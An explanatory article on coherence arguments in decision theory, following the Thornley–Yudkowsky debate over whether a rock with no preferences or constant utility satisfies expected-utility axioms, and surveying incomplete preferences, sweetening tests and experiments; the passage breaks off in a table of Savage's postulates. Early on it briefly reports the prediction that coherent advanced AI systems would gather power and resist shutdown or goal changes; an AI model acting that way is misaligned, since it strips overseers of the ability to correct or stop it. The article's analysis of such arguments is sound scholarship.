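# Do agents with no preferences or constant utility satisfy coherence and dominance requirements?

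## The coherence argument and the example of the rock

Coherence arguments come from decision theory, the study of how agents choose among options. They claim that an agent either chooses as if it were maximizing expected utility or is liable to act in a way that is worse by its own lights than another available option. Writers on AI safety have used these arguments since the late 2000s to predict how very capable AI systems will behave. A common example in the debate about them is a rock. It is inert and wants nothing, so it seems unable to do badly by its own lights, yet it is odd to call it a maximizer.

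### Preference, utility and dominated strategies

In decision theory, an agent is anything that makes choices, such as a person, a company, or perhaps a computer program. An agent weakly prefers X to Y when X is at least as good as Y to it. If Y is also at least as good as X, the agent is indifferent between them; otherwise, it strictly prefers X. A utility function represents these preferences with numbers, giving higher numbers to outcomes the agent likes more. An agent often does not know which outcome a choice will bring. The expected utility of the choice is then calculated by multiplying the utility of each possible outcome by that outcome's probability and adding the results.

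Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent defender of coherence arguments, gives a simple example in his essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). Someone values an apple at 1, an orange at 2 and a plum at 0.5. She has one apple, and a friend offers to exchange it for a bet on a fair coin that gives her an orange on heads and three plums on tails. The expected utility of the bet is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1.75, against 1 for keeping the apple, so she should accept. She should accept whatever the odds, because she values either result more than the apple. If tails brings only one plum, her choice depends on the odds. With a fair coin the bet is worth 1.25 and she should still take it, but with a coin that lands heads one time in five it is worth 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.8, and she should keep her apple.

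The individual utility figures have no meaning on their own, since doubling all of them or adding a million to each would not change any choice. Yudkowsky stresses that utility is not an extra good that people should pursue in addition to the things they want.

A strategy is dominated when some available alternative is better in at least one respect and worse in none. The same essay illustrates this with a trader called Alice, who starts with 8 apples and 1 orange. She gives 8 apples for 2 oranges, then 1 orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples. She ends with 5 apples and 1 orange, whereas refusing every trade would have left her with three more apples and the same number of oranges. No fixed exchange rate between apples and oranges would justify all three trades. Coherence arguments use this connection between her inconsistent prices and her loss of apples.

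The verdict on Alice holds only if apples have some positive value to her, a condition Yudkowsky includes. If she had no use for apples, an observer counting fruit could still say that she had done worse, but she would not have done worse by her own standards.

### The argument about advanced AI

In February 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley published an essay that laid out the coherence argument about AI in order to attack it. His reconstruction has two premises and a conclusion:

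1. There are coherence theorems, which state that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless it can be represented as maximizing expected utility.
2. Sufficiently advanced artificial agents will not pursue dominated strategies.
3. So sufficiently advanced artificial agents will be representable as maximizing expected utility.

An agent is "representable" as an expected utility maximizer if its choices maximize expected utility for some utility function and some probabilities. The agent need not calculate anything or store any utilities. People who accept the conclusion usually go on to predict that such agents will look goal-directed, will gather power and resources whatever their final aims, and will resist attempts to shut them down or change their goals. Because of these predictions, a technical point about preferences came to matter to people worried about AI.

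*Coherence theorems*, an article on the now-archived explanatory site Arbital, gives a rationale for the second premise. Whatever process made a very advanced AI so capable would presumably have removed any self-defeating behaviour that humans can spot, so the AI would look coherent to them. This is a modest claim about how the system appears to humans. Thornley did not challenge this premise and instead disputed the first.

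Katja Grace had reconstructed the argument earlier, in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021), while defending the link between coherence and goal-directedness against the alignment researcher Rohin Shah. Her version opens with "Whatever things you care about", which assumes that the agent cares about something. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* explicitly limits the arguments to creatures with preferences that their own choices might thwart. There are presumably possible entities to which the arguments do not apply at all, and a rock would be an obvious candidate if it has no preferences.

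### Representation theorems and coherence theorems

Thornley attacks the first premise by distinguishing between two kinds of mathematical result. One kind, the representation theorem, states that if an agent's preferences satisfy certain axioms, the agent maximizes the expectation of some utility function. The best-known example, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, has four axioms. Its converse also holds, so an agent who violates any of the axioms cannot be represented as maximizing expected utility. One of the four is completeness, which requires that of any two options, at least one is at least as good as the other for the agent. The theorem does not mention loss, exploitation or dominated strategies, so it does not settle whether an agent loses anything by violating an axiom.

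Thornley uses "coherence theorem" to mean a theorem stating that an agent who cannot be represented as an expected-utility maximizer is liable to pursue a dominated strategy.

Yudkowsky's essay illustrates a result with a penalty through Robert, a hospital administrator who has $100 million to spend on options that save different numbers of lives at different costs. He doesn't value money in itself and counts every life equally. If he saves as many lives as the budget allows, an observer can infer a consistent price per life from his decisions, say $500,000, because he takes the options that save lives for less than that and rejects those that cost more. (The price is less exact when options are large and indivisible.) If no single price fits his decisions, he could have saved more people with the same money, and those additional lives are the penalty. The price describes what Robert does,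 though he may never have thought of one and might find the idea repugnant. But the argument assumes that he wants to save lives. If he didn't, reallocating the budget to save more people would be no improvement for him.

Thornley examined the theorems that earlier authors had cited, found none that establishes the first premise, and concluded that there are no coherence theorems. The theorems of Leonard Savage and of Ethan Bolker and Richard Jeffrey are representation theorems, like von Neumann and Morgenstern's. Cox's theorem concerns degrees of belief and involves no penalty. Dutch book arguments do involve a penalty, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens, but they constrain an agent's degrees of belief, not its preferences. The complete class theorem, a result in statistics that goes back to Abraham Wald, comes closest because it ties avoiding dominated strategies to maximizing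 expected utility, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are already complete and transitive.

Many readers thought Thornley's conclusion followed only from how he defined "coherence theorem". Arbital's account is broader. It begins much as his does, with theorems on which an agent's beliefs or behaviour "must be viewable as consistent in way X, or else penalty Y happens". It then adds results that map coherent beliefs or decisions onto some mathematical structure and carry no penalty, and its list of examples includes von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* uses a similarly open formula, in which an agent avoids "shooting yourself in the foot in sense X" and X may vary from theorem to theorem. Oliver Habryka, commenting on Thornley's essay, called the narrow definition a bad one. He used the term loosely, for results showing that an agent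 who follows certain principles must have a certain property.

Shah objected more specifically that nobody lists every assumption when describing a theorem in ordinary English, so it is unreasonable to call a description an error for leaving one out. He also offered a small theorem. Suppose a function gives, for every pair of possible worlds, the amount an agent would pay to move from one to the other. If no one can take the agent's money by leading it around a cycle of worlds, its preferences are not cyclic. Thornley accepted the proof but said it was not the theorem he had asked for, because an agent can have acyclic preferences without maximizing expected utility. Shah himself pointed out that the theorem assumes completeness, because the function gives a price for every pair.

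The two ended up mostly agreeing on the mathematics. Both accept that, by the complete class theorem, if an agent has complete and transitive preferences, it is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless it can be represented as maximizing expected utility. They still disagreed about whether earlier writers were wrong to leave out the condition on preferences. A later piece, *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, tries to give a clean example of a coherence theorem, but it also needs a substantive restriction. The agent's values must concern only the final state of the world, because if rewards along the way could be chosen freely, any behaviour would be optimal under some choice of rewards.

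The critics have a fair case about the word, since Arbital's list shows that people used it broadly. Thornley replied that the broad usage does not help the argument, because however X and Y are filled in, either the first premise is false or it no longer supports the conclusion. This seems right for the premise he wrote down. But his reply does not address the conditional version, which may be all the argument needs for someone who thinks a powerful AI will obviously have complete preferences.

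### How the rock came into it

In the discussion under Thornley's essay, Yudkowsky claimed that a money-pump argument, in which an agent accepts a series of trades that leaves it worse off, could be combined with the complete class theorem to give at least one coherence theorem. He concluded that Thornley's thesis was false. Thornley answered that the money pump rules out circular preferences but does not establish full transitivity, and that agents with incomplete preferences can avoid exploitation by following a suitable policy. Yudkowsky asked how any of this avoided the complete class theorem's conclusion about dominated strategies. He said that domination mattered and representability did not matter at all. Thornley replied that the theorem assumes complete preferences and so does not apply to an agent without them.

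On 1 March 2023, Yudkowsky replied that Thornley's reasoning, taken to its limit, amounts to picking up a rock and announcing that "the complete class theorem doesn't apply to it", since the rock has no ordered preferences about anything. He asked how Thornley's case was different, and asked for an example of a powerful thing that could steer the future, could not be viewed as a Bayesian (an agent with consistent probabilities that it updates on evidence), and still was not dominated.

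Yudkowsky thus introduced the rock in defense of coherence theorems, as a criticism of Thornley. He argued that a rock would be a ridiculous counterexample, because a theorem about things that want something is not weakened by failing to apply to a thing that wants nothing. He considered Thornley's agents with incomplete preferences ridiculous in the same way, though less obviously.

Thornley replied the same day that Yudkowsky was "pushing towards the wrong limit". He said that a rock can be represented as indifferent between all options, and that an agent indifferent between all options has complete preferences, because for any two options, each is at least as good as the other. On this view, the rock is not an example of incomplete preferences. The agents Thornley had in mind have preferential gaps, which are pairs of options where neither is at least as good as the other. An agent can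 show such gaps only if it also has some definite preferences. He described an agent "as powerful and future-steering as you like" that strictly prefers A to a slightly worse version of A, and has a gap between each of these and some third option B.

His reply is that the rock can be represented as indifferent, which is a more cautious claim than that it really is indifferent. Yudkowsky's remark had described the rock as having no preferences at all. They were therefore using the same example to make opposite points under different descriptions, and neither had argued that his description was correct.

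The example of A and B did not satisfy Yudkowsky either. He wanted an example of what the agent actually does under a couple of different inputs, with behaviour that one could call incoherent yet not dominated. He was then asked what he meant by "incoherent", since the discussion would be circular if it only meant "not an expected-utility maximizer". On 8 March he answered by restating the charge. He proposed a description of Thornley's refutation in which Thornley points to a rock and says that it is not coherent but cannot be dominated either, because it has no preferences. He asked whether the refutation contained anything more than rocks, and things partway between rocks and agents, which lack preferences about various matters and which Thornley then declines to call dominated.

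A week earlier, the complaint had been about a theorem that fails to apply. The restatement shifted it slightly, to the word "dominated" and whether an object with no preferences to frustrate avoids that label too easily. One participant protested that Thornley was instead discussing things that are definitely agents and definitely have preferences.

On 9 March a commenter using the name eapi wrote that the rock did not seem a useful example. Eapi argued that the rock is incoherent if you view it as having no preferences, but coherent if you view it as having a constant utility function, which gives every outcome the same number. In both cases it is not dominated. Eapi concluded that the rock was "just a fancy Rorschach test". The rock behaves the same under both views, so observing it could not settle whether to call it coherent.

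The exchange leaves two questions that are easily confused. The first is whether the rock meets the requirements, meaning the axioms of expected-utility theory and the ban on dominated strategies. The second is whether the rock tests the theorems, meaning that they could have turned out wrong about it. The rock might meet every requirement only because nothing about it could ever count as a failure, in which case it would not test the theorems.

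## No preferences, indifference and incomparability

The rock has different preferences under Eapi's two views of it, and three options, A, B and C, are enough to show the difference. X ≽ Y means "X is at least as good as Y for this agent". There are nine ordered pairs, including each option paired with itself. A weak-preference relation is a list of the pairs for which ≽ holds.

### Three relations without a strict preference

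The empty and identity relations are two ways of having no preferences. The empty relation contains no pairs, so not even A ≽ A holds. The identity relation contains only A ≽ A, B ≽ B and C ≽ C, so each option is as good as itself but isn't ranked against the others. The universal relation contains all nine pairs, so every option is as good as every other, and an agent with this relation is universally indifferent.

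Hara, Ok and Riella (2015) give the standard definitions of the relevant properties in *Coalitional Expected Multi-Utility Theory*. A relation ≽ is reflexive if X ≽ X for every option X, transitive if X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z together imply X ≽ Z, and complete if X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X for every X and Y.

The empty relation is neither reflexive nor complete, and it is transitive only vacuously, because it contains no pairs. The identity relation is reflexive, and it is transitive because X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z both hold only when X, Y and Z are the same option. It is not complete, because neither A ≽ B nor B ≽ A holds when A and B are different options. The universal relation contains every pair, so it has all three properties.

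None of these relations contains a strict preference, which requires X ≽ Y without Y ≽ X. Under the empty relation, X ≽ Y never holds. Under the identity relation, X ≽ Y holds only when X and Y are the same option, so Y ≽ X holds too. Under the universal relation, Y ≽ X always holds.

A utility function u represents a weak-preference relation if X ≽ Y holds exactly when u(X) is at least as large as u(Y). Every number is at least as large as itself, so no function represents the empty relation. Of any two numbers, one is at least as large as the other, so no function represents the identity relation. A function can represent the universal relation, but only if it is constant, because A ≽ B and B ≽ A together require u(A) and u(B) to be equal, and the same reasoning applies to C. If every outcome has utility 5, any gamble among them also has expected utility 5.

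Decision theorists rarely consider the empty relation. Hara and colleagues define a relation as a nonempty list of pairs, which excludes it, and they say the theory of choice under risk starts from a reflexive relation. Reflexivity is a harmless assumption about anyone who compares options, since they will find A as good as itself. A rock compares nothing, so the empty relation is arguably the more literal description of it. But the theory can handle another version of having no preferences, the identity relation, which relates each option only to itself and already violates completeness.

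### Maximal and optimal choice

In *Reason and Justice* (2016), the economist Amartya Sen calls an option maximal if no available option is better, and optimal if it is at least as good as every other available option. Ordinary talk of "the best option" doesn't distinguish between the two. An optimal option is always maximal. A maximal option is also optimal if the ranking is transitive and leaves no pair unranked, but otherwise it may not be.

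If an agent may choose any maximal option, it may choose A, B or C under any of the three relations, because nothing is strictly preferred to any of them. If it may choose only optimal options, the universal relation still permits all three, while the identity and empty relations permit none. The identity and empty relations give different results only when the menu has a single option, such as A, and the rule requires the chosen option to be at least as good as everything on the menu, including itself. In that case, only the identity relation permits A.

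| | Empty relation | Identity relation | Universal relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs for which ≽ holds | none | A ≽ A, B ≽ B, C ≽ C | all nine |
| Reflexive | no | yes | yes |
| Transitive | yes | yes | yes |
| Complete | no | no | yes |
| Strict preferences | none | none | none |
| Utility function | none | none | any constant function |
| Maximal options among A, B and C | all | all | all |
| Optimal options among A, B and C | none | none | all |

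Sen argues that reasoned choice requires only a maximal option. He imagines a man called Ashraf who can prevent one of two terrorist acts but not both. One would destroy the historic city of Nineveh without killing anyone, and the other would kill a thousand people elsewhere. After thinking as hard as he can, Ashraf may conclude that neither outcome is at least as good as the other. Sen thinks Ashraf has then answered the question, because "Is x at least as good as y?" and "Is y at least as good as x?" both have a definite answer, which is no. Ashraf can still sensibly pick either outcome, because both are better than many others. Sen had made the related point in *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997) that people may have to choose even if they have not finished judging.

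He also separates assertive incompleteness, a settled conclusion like Ashraf's, from tentative incompleteness, which more information or thought might remove. His example of the tentative kind is Buridan's ass, the donkey that starved because it could not work out which of two haystacks was better, when it should have gone to either.

Both examples include strict preferences. Ashraf would rather lose Nineveh than the whole of Syria, and the donkey is better off eating than starving. These preferences rule out some options, so the maximal standard gives Ashraf and the donkey guidance. The same standard rules out nothing for a rock. Neither kind of incompleteness fits the rock well, since it has not reached a conclusion and is not waiting for information.

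### The sweetening test

When an agent has no strict preference between two options, it may be indifferent or it may have a preferential gap. Thornley's essay uses sweetening to tell these apart. Suppose someone has no strict preference between two pots, P and Q, each containing ten dollar bills. If she is indifferent, we would expect a small change to either pot to create a strict preference. This is what happens here, since she will strictly prefer P if a dollar is added to it and Q if a dollar is removed from P instead.

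Thornley's contrasting example is a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. The agent again has no strict preference. She may still have none when a dollar is added to the egg, although she would certainly rather have the egg with a dollar than the egg alone. In that case, Thornley concludes that she has a preferential gap between the egg and the album.

The test relies on transitivity. Suppose an agent is indifferent between P and Q and strictly prefers P+ to P. Then P+ ≽ P and P ≽ Q, so P+ ≽ Q. If Q ≽ P+ also held, then P ≽ Q and Q ≽ P+ would give P ≽ P+, which contradicts the strict preference for P+ over P. So the agent must strictly prefer P+ to Q. Therefore, if someone with transitive preferences has no strict preference between the egg and the album, and still has none after one of them is sweetened, she cannot be indifferent between them.

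Although a sweetening that fails to break a tie establishes a gap, a tie that breaks under every sweetening does not quite establish indifference. Suppose that neither the egg nor the album is at least as good as the other, but that anything the agent strictly prefers to one it also strictly prefers to the other, and anything it ranks strictly below one it also ranks strictly below the other. Any sweetening of the egg would then make it strictly better than the album. These preferences are consistent and transitive and contain a gap, but the sweetening test would classify them as indifference.

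### What the test can find in a rock

A sweetened option is one that the agent strictly prefers to the original. Adding a dollar sweetens an egg for somebody who wants money, but no amount of money sweetens anything for an object that has no strict preferences. Under the empty, identity and universal relations, no option has a sweetened or soured version, so the test cannot be applied.

Thornley's reply to Yudkowsky about the rock therefore needs care, because he defines a preferential gap differently there than in his essay. In the essay he defines it in terms of weak preference, so the identity relation has a gap between every two different options and is as incomplete as a reflexive relation can be. In the reply he wrote that an agent has a gap between two options if and only if it lacks a strict preference between them and this lack is insensitive to some sweetening or souring. By that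 definition the identity relation has no gaps, because without strict preferences there are no sweetenings or sourings. The two definitions agree about the egg and the album but disagree about objects without strict preferences, such as the rock.

So his reply shows only that the rock can be represented as having complete preferences. Three options allow five reflexive and transitive relations without a strict preference: the identity relation, the universal relation, and three in which two options are equally good and the third is unranked against both. All five make every option maximal, but only the universal relation is complete. The rock's behaviour gives no reason to choose the universal relation over the other four.

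This gives some support to Yudkowsky's idea of taking Thornley's argument to a limit. If the powerful agent from Thornley's reply loses its one strict preference and gains no new comparisons, it is left with the identity relation, which describes a rock with no preferences. Reaching the universal relation would require adding comparisons that the agent never made. But whatever we conclude about the rock, the original agent still has its preferential gap, which the sweetening test can reveal.

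### Strict preference as the starting point

The disagreement over the rock depends on taking weak preference as basic and defining strict preference and indifference from it. If strict preference is basic instead, and an agent counts as indifferent between two options whenever it strictly prefers neither, the empty, identity and universal relations can't be distinguished, because none of them includes a strict preference. The rock is then indifferent between all options by definition, and Thornley's reply is correct.

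On this approach, completeness no longer rules anything out, since any two options are either strictly ranked or indifferent. The agent now counts as indifferent between the egg and the album, and between the album and the egg with a dollar, yet she strictly prefers the egg with a dollar to the egg, so her indifference is not transitive. The same pattern counts as a failure of completeness when preferences are described in terms of weak preference. The theorist still needs an extra requirement to exclude it, namely that indifference be transitive. The rock also meets this requirement, because it is indifferent between all options.

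A more demanding definition based on strict preference treats an agent as indifferent between two options only if they are equivalent, meaning that the agent strictly prefers the same things to both and strictly prefers both to the same things. The egg and the album are not equivalent, because the egg with a dollar is strictly better than the egg but not strictly better than the album. All of the rock's options are equivalent, so the rock is universally indifferent under this definition too.

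The main reason for using weak preference is that the absence of strict preference seems to cover more than one state of mind. Liu (2020), in *Incomplete Preference and Indeterminate Comparative Probabilities*, recounts that Leonard Savage, whose theorem is on Thornley's list, was tempted to allow some acts to be incomparable, to express "introspective sensations of indecision or vacillation" that people may be reluctant to call indifference. Savage suspected that the idea was a blind alley, but added that only an enthusiastic exploration could tell. His reason for distinguishing indecision from indifference does not apply to a rock, which presumably has no such sensations. It therefore seems reasonable to treat the choice between the identity and universal relations as a matter of convention for rocks, though not for people.

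### When choices reveal indecision

Economists often infer preferences from choices. In *Indifference or indecisiveness?*, Eliaz and Ok (2006) show that an agent's choices can sometimes reveal whether it is undecided or indifferent. They dispute the view, which many economists have held, that preferences inferred from choices must be complete.

Their data are the options that an agent would be willing to choose from each possible menu. The usual consistency condition on such data is the weak axiom of revealed preference. It requires that if two menus both contain X and Y, and an agent is willing to choose X from the first and Y from the second, then it is also willing to choose X from the second. The woman with the egg and the album violates it. She is willing to take the plain egg when the only alternative is the album. When she is offered the egg, the egg with a dollar, and the album, she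 is willing to take the album but not the plain egg, because the egg with a dollar is better. The weak axiom requires her to be willing to take the plain egg too.

Eliaz and Ok replace this axiom with a weaker one about non-inferiority. Roughly, an agent may reject an option from a menu only if it is willing to choose some other option from that menu and never chooses the rejected one when that other option is available. The woman satisfies this condition. She rejects the plain egg, and she never chooses it when the egg with a dollar is available. Choices that meet this condition are those of an agent who picks maximal options under a transitive and possibly incomplete preference relation.

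An observer can infer indecision from such choices when a third option compares differently with the two tied options. She prefers the egg with a dollar to the egg but not to the album, so the egg and the album are not interchangeable for her. Without such a third option, an observer would have no evidence that she was anything but indifferent. The third option must be strictly better or worse than one of the tied options, so the method works only if she has at least one strict preference.

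An agent with the identity relation and an agent with the universal relation will both take anything from any menu if they are willing to take any maximal option. Both satisfy the original weak axiom, and adding a third option never makes another option unacceptable to either. To distinguish the two relations, Eliaz and Ok consider only regular preferences, in which any two incomparable options differ in how the agent strictly ranks them against some third option. The identity relation is not regular, so their method classifies the rock as universally indifferent. *Regular preorders and behavioral indifference* (2016) shows that any pattern of choices that some incomplete preference relation explains also has a regular explanation, so requiring regularity does not limit which choices can be explained. The rock's classification therefore reflects a convention for interpreting choices, not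 a discovery about the rock.

Observers of a real rock have even less evidence, because they see only what it does and not what it would be willing to do. The rock stays where it is, which would also fit a rule proposed by the economist Truman Bewley, under which an undecided agent keeps what it has unless something strictly better is available.

### Representation by a set of utility functions

A set of utility functions can represent incomplete preferences, though no single function can. According to Hara and colleagues, Robert Aumann began this line of research in 1962, and Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok proved a precise version of this claim for lotteries (gambles with known probabilities) in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom* (2004). Suppose an agent's weak preferences among lotteries satisfy the standard expected-utility axioms except completeness, and the set of possible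 prizes is a compact metric space (any finite set qualifies). Then there is a set of utility functions such that lottery p is at least as good as lottery q exactly when every function in the set gives p at least as high an expected utility as q.

Two utility functions are enough to represent the agent's preferences over the egg and the album. The first assigns 4 to the egg, 5 to the egg with a dollar and 1 to the album. The second assigns them 1, 2 and 4 respectively. Both functions rank the egg with a dollar above the egg alone, so the agent strictly prefers the egg with a dollar. The first function ranks the album below both versions of the egg and the second ranks it above both, so the agent has a gap between the album and each version of the egg.

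The functions can also rank some gambles involving the album the same way. A lottery with a 90% chance of the egg with a dollar and a 10% chance of the album has an expected utility of 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 1 = 4.6 under one function and 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 4 = 2.2 under the other. The plain egg has utilities of 4 and 1, so the agent strictly prefers the lottery. If the chances are even, the lottery is worth 3 under both functions, which is less than 4 but more than 1, so there is again a preferential gap between the lottery and the egg.

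The identity relation corresponds to the set of all utility functions. For any two different lotteries over A, B and C, some outcome is more likely in the first and another is more likely in the second, because the probabilities in each lottery add up to one. A function that gives 1 to the outcome that is more likely in the first lottery and 0 to the rest ranks the first lottery higher, and a similar function for the other outcome ranks the second higher. So no lottery ranks at least as high as a different lottery under every function, which means each lottery is at least as good only as itself.

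Three functions, each giving 1 to one outcome and 0 to the other two, would represent the same preferences as the set of all functions on A, B and C. Dubra and colleagues show that the representing set is unique in a well-defined sense that allows for this kind of redundancy. If every function in a set agrees on a ranking, then so does any function obtained by adding them together, multiplying them by positive numbers or adding constants. These operations can produce every function on A, B and C from the original three.

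A single constant utility function represents the universal relation, because it gives every lottery the same expected utility and so makes each lottery at least as good as every other. The empty relation has no such representation, because every utility function makes each lottery at least as good as itself.

Read literally, the theorem makes an empty set of utility functions represent universal indifference, even though such a set might seem to describe an object with no preferences. The theorem's condition is that every function in the set gives p at least as high an expected utility as q, and an empty set meets this condition automatically for any p and q. The identity relation is the opposite extreme, since representing it requires the set to include every possible valuation of the outcomes. A constant function seems a more natural description of a rock, because nothing about a rock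 suggests conflicting valuations. This is only weak evidence for choosing that description, though, because neither representation makes any claim about what happens inside the object.

The later paper *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* shows that a standard continuity condition is not always sufficient for this kind of representation when the space of options has uncountably many dimensions. This problem does not arise with three outcomes.

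Incompleteness can also come from beliefs. *Revealed Incomplete Preferences* (Nielsen and Rigotti, 2022) describes Bewley's model, in which an agent has one utility function but a set of probability distributions, and ranks one gamble above another only if it has higher expected utility under every distribution. Someone choosing between insurance policies might be unsure how likely she is to fall ill, which Bewley's model covers, or how much risk she can tolerate, which Aumann's covers. Uncertain beliefs alone could not produce a rock with the identity relation, because probabilities make no difference when outcomes are certain, and the single utility function would then rank A, B and C or make them equal.

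### Experiments on people

The difference between indifference and incomparability would matter less if people never had preferential gaps. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern thought it might be more realistic to allow for such gaps. Economists have since looked for them in experiments. This is difficult because most experiments require participants to choose, so even a person with a gap will pick something.

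Nielsen and Rigotti tried to avoid this problem in an experiment with 639 online participants. Each gamble paid one amount if the Merriam-Webster dictionary's word of the day on a future date was a verb and another amount if it was not. Participants compared 25 gambles with each of two reference gambles, one paying $11 for a verb and $9 otherwise, and the other paying $2 for a verb and $14 otherwise. For each pair, they could rank one gamble higher, rank the two "exactly the same", or say that they did not know how they ranked them.

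In this format, someone who always answered "exactly the same" would be reporting the universal relation. Someone who answered "I don't know" for every pair of different gambles would be reporting the identity relation.

To encourage honest answers, the experimenters told participants that a computer would estimate their preferences from their answers and use the estimate to choose a gamble for them from a pair they had not seen. The computer ignored any pair for which a participant had answered "I don't know", so participants had a reason to state preferences they were sure about and no reason to invent others. The experimenters acknowledge that this procedure does not guarantee truthful answers under every belief participants might hold about how it works, but their checks for manipulation found little sign of it.

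They found that 39% of participants reported at least one gap, though gaps made up about 3% of all comparisons. Participants who reported any gaps averaged 3.3 gaps in 50 comparisons, with a maximum of 17. Reports of indifference were slightly more common, at about 4.5%, and almost everyone reported indifference when comparing a reference gamble with itself. People took longest to respond when they answered "I don't know". Of those who gave this answer, 75% later explained that they did not know which gamble they preferred, and another 17% said they did not know how to compare them. In a version with more complex and ambiguous gambles, 76% of participants reported at least one gap.

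Nielsen and Rigotti conclude that most of the incompleteness comes from imprecise tastes, in this case attitudes to risk. Uncertainty about the word of the day seems to explain less of it. Among participants who said they were certain of their estimate of the chance of a verb, 36% still reported a gap, compared with 43% of those who were uncertain. One participant was sure the chance was exactly 40% and still reported 14 gaps. When the experimenters told people the probability, the same percentage reported gaps.

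The same participants also made all 50 comparisons without the option to report indifference or answer "I don't know". Their choices violated transitivity far more often in this version, and the reported gaps and indifferences could account for about a third of the violations. Between the two versions, 95% of participants reversed at least one strict preference. The authors interpret these reversals as gaps that people had not reported or were unaware of. They acknowledge that mistakes or changing preferences could also produce reversals, so this inference is less direct than the 39% figure. But reversals were most common on the questions where other participants most often answered "I don't know", as one would expect if some reversals reflected gaps.

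Other experiments infer gaps in preferences from choices alone. In *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* (2019), Cettolin and Riedl found that about half of their participants made choices that conflict with complete preferences, given an additional assumption about mixing gambles with certain outcomes. Their analysis indicated that mistakes, distorted probabilities and intransitive indifference could not explain the pattern. The choices could still be consistent with complete preferences if the additional assumption is dropped, and Cettolin and Riedl designed a second experiment to distinguish between these explanations.

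*Choice, deferral, and consistency* (2022) provides another kind of evidence, from people who were allowed to put off a decision. Most participants who sometimes deferred departed from utility maximization mainly by deferring, rather than by choosing inconsistently. Most of them were better explained by a model with transitive but incomplete preferences, in which people choose only when they find an option that is optimal in Sen's sense. An agent with the identity relation that followed this rule would behave like a rock, never choosing among two or more options.

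*Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (Gerasimou, 2021) uses a newer design meant to identify both indifference and indecision in the same people. Participants could express indifference by selecting several items from a menu, and in one version they could avoid or delay choosing at a small expected cost. Over 50 decisions, either utility maximization or one of two models of incomplete preferences explained the choices of about 55% of participants well.

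The small cost of delay makes the evidence more informative, because a participant who is indifferent between two items has no reason to pay to delay choosing. If she pays, that suggests she cannot compare them. This inference assumes that she would rather keep her money, just as the sweetening test assumes that the egg's owner would like another dollar. No payment would be a cost to a rock, so even this design could not be used to distinguish indecision from indifference in a rock.

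## What expected-utility theorems say about total indifference

An agent that is indifferent between all options may behave just like an agent that compares none of them, but only the indifferent agent has complete preferences. The indifferent agent also satisfies the rest of von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms for expected utility, and six of Savage's seven. Savage included the axiom it fails so that an observer could infer an agent's beliefs from its choices.

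### Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is about preferences among lotteries. A mixture of two lotteries p and r gives the agent p with some probability and r otherwise. In a common modern formulation, the axioms are:

1. Completeness: for any lotteries p and q, p ≽ q or q ≽ p.
2. Transitivity: if p ≽ q and q ≽ r, then p ≽ r.
3. Independence: if the agent strictly prefers p to q, it also strictly prefers a mixture of p and r to a mixture of q and r in the same proportions, as long as p has some chance.
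4. Continuity: if the agent strictly prefers p to q and q to r, then it strictly prefers some mixture of p and r to q, and strictly prefers q to some other mixture of p and r.

Independence requires that someone who prefers an apple to an orange also prefer a 30% chance of an apple (and otherwise a plum) to a 30% chance of an orange (and otherwise a plum). Continuity rules out an outcome so terrible that no chance of it, however small, is worth taking for something better.

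An agent that is indifferent between all lotteries satisfies completeness and transitivity, because it regards every lottery as at least as good as every other. Independence and continuity apply only when an agent has a strict preference, so this agent satisfies them too.

Other standard formulations of the axioms give the same result. Some textbooks state independence in terms of weak preference, so that p ≽ q exactly when the mixture containing p is at least as good as the mixture containing q. For the indifferent agent, both always hold. One version of continuity requires that the set of probabilities at which a mixture of p and r is at least as good as q contain its own boundary points. For the indifferent agent, it does, because the set contains every probability from 0 to 1.

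The theorem therefore covers constant utility functions. Their values are as well determined as those of any other utility function, because utility functions for the same preferences over lotteries can differ only by a positive multiple and an added constant. For example, a function that assigns 5 to everything differs from one that assigns 12 to everything only by an added 7.

However, the usual way of constructing a utility function breaks down for a universally indifferent agent. We assign 1 to the best outcome and 0 to the worst, then find the gamble between them that the agent considers as good as some other outcome. If an orange is as good as a 40% chance of the best outcome and a 60% chance of the worst, its utility is 0.4. But a universally indifferent agent considers an orange as good as every such gamble, so the method doesn't determine its utility. A proof can handle this case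 separately by assigning every outcome the same number when the best and worst are equally good.

If the rock is indifferent between all lotteries, it satisfies all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. If it has no preferences, it violates only completeness, whether we represent this with the empty relation or with the identity relation, which relates each lottery only to itself.

Many philosophers would not count that failure against it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, many hold that rationality constrains the judgments an agent makes but doesn't require it to have a judgment about everything. Most decision theorists, following Richard Jeffrey, instead require preferences to be coherently extendible, meaning that someone could fill in the missing comparisons without violating any of the other requirements. The identity and empty relations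 pass this test because adding every missing comparison turns either of them into the universal relation. Many other completions would also work, since neither relation contains any strict preferences.

### Savage's postulates

Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, derives probabilities from preferences, whereas von Neumann and Morgenstern take them as given. A person chooses among acts, and the consequence of each act depends on the true state of the world. In Savage's example, someone making an omelette has broken five good eggs into a bowl and has a sixth that may be rotten. Breaking it into the bowl gives a six-egg omelette if it is good and ruins the other five eggs if it is rotten. Breaking it into a saucer first protects the omelette but leaves a saucer to wash, and throwing it away guarantees a five-egg omelette. An event is a set of states, such as those in which the sixth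 egg is good.

Savage has seven postulates, P1 to P7. P3 involves null events, which are roughly events that make no difference to the person's preferences.

| Postulate | What it requires | Under universal indifference |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | Preferences among acts are complete and transitive. | Holds, since every act is at least as good as every other. |
| P2 | If two acts have the same consequences outside an event, the preference between them does not depend on what those shared consequences are. | Holds, since the agent is indifferent whatever they are. |
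| P3 | Learning that an event has occurred does not change preferences between consequences, unless the event is null. | Holds, since the agent is indifferent before and after. |
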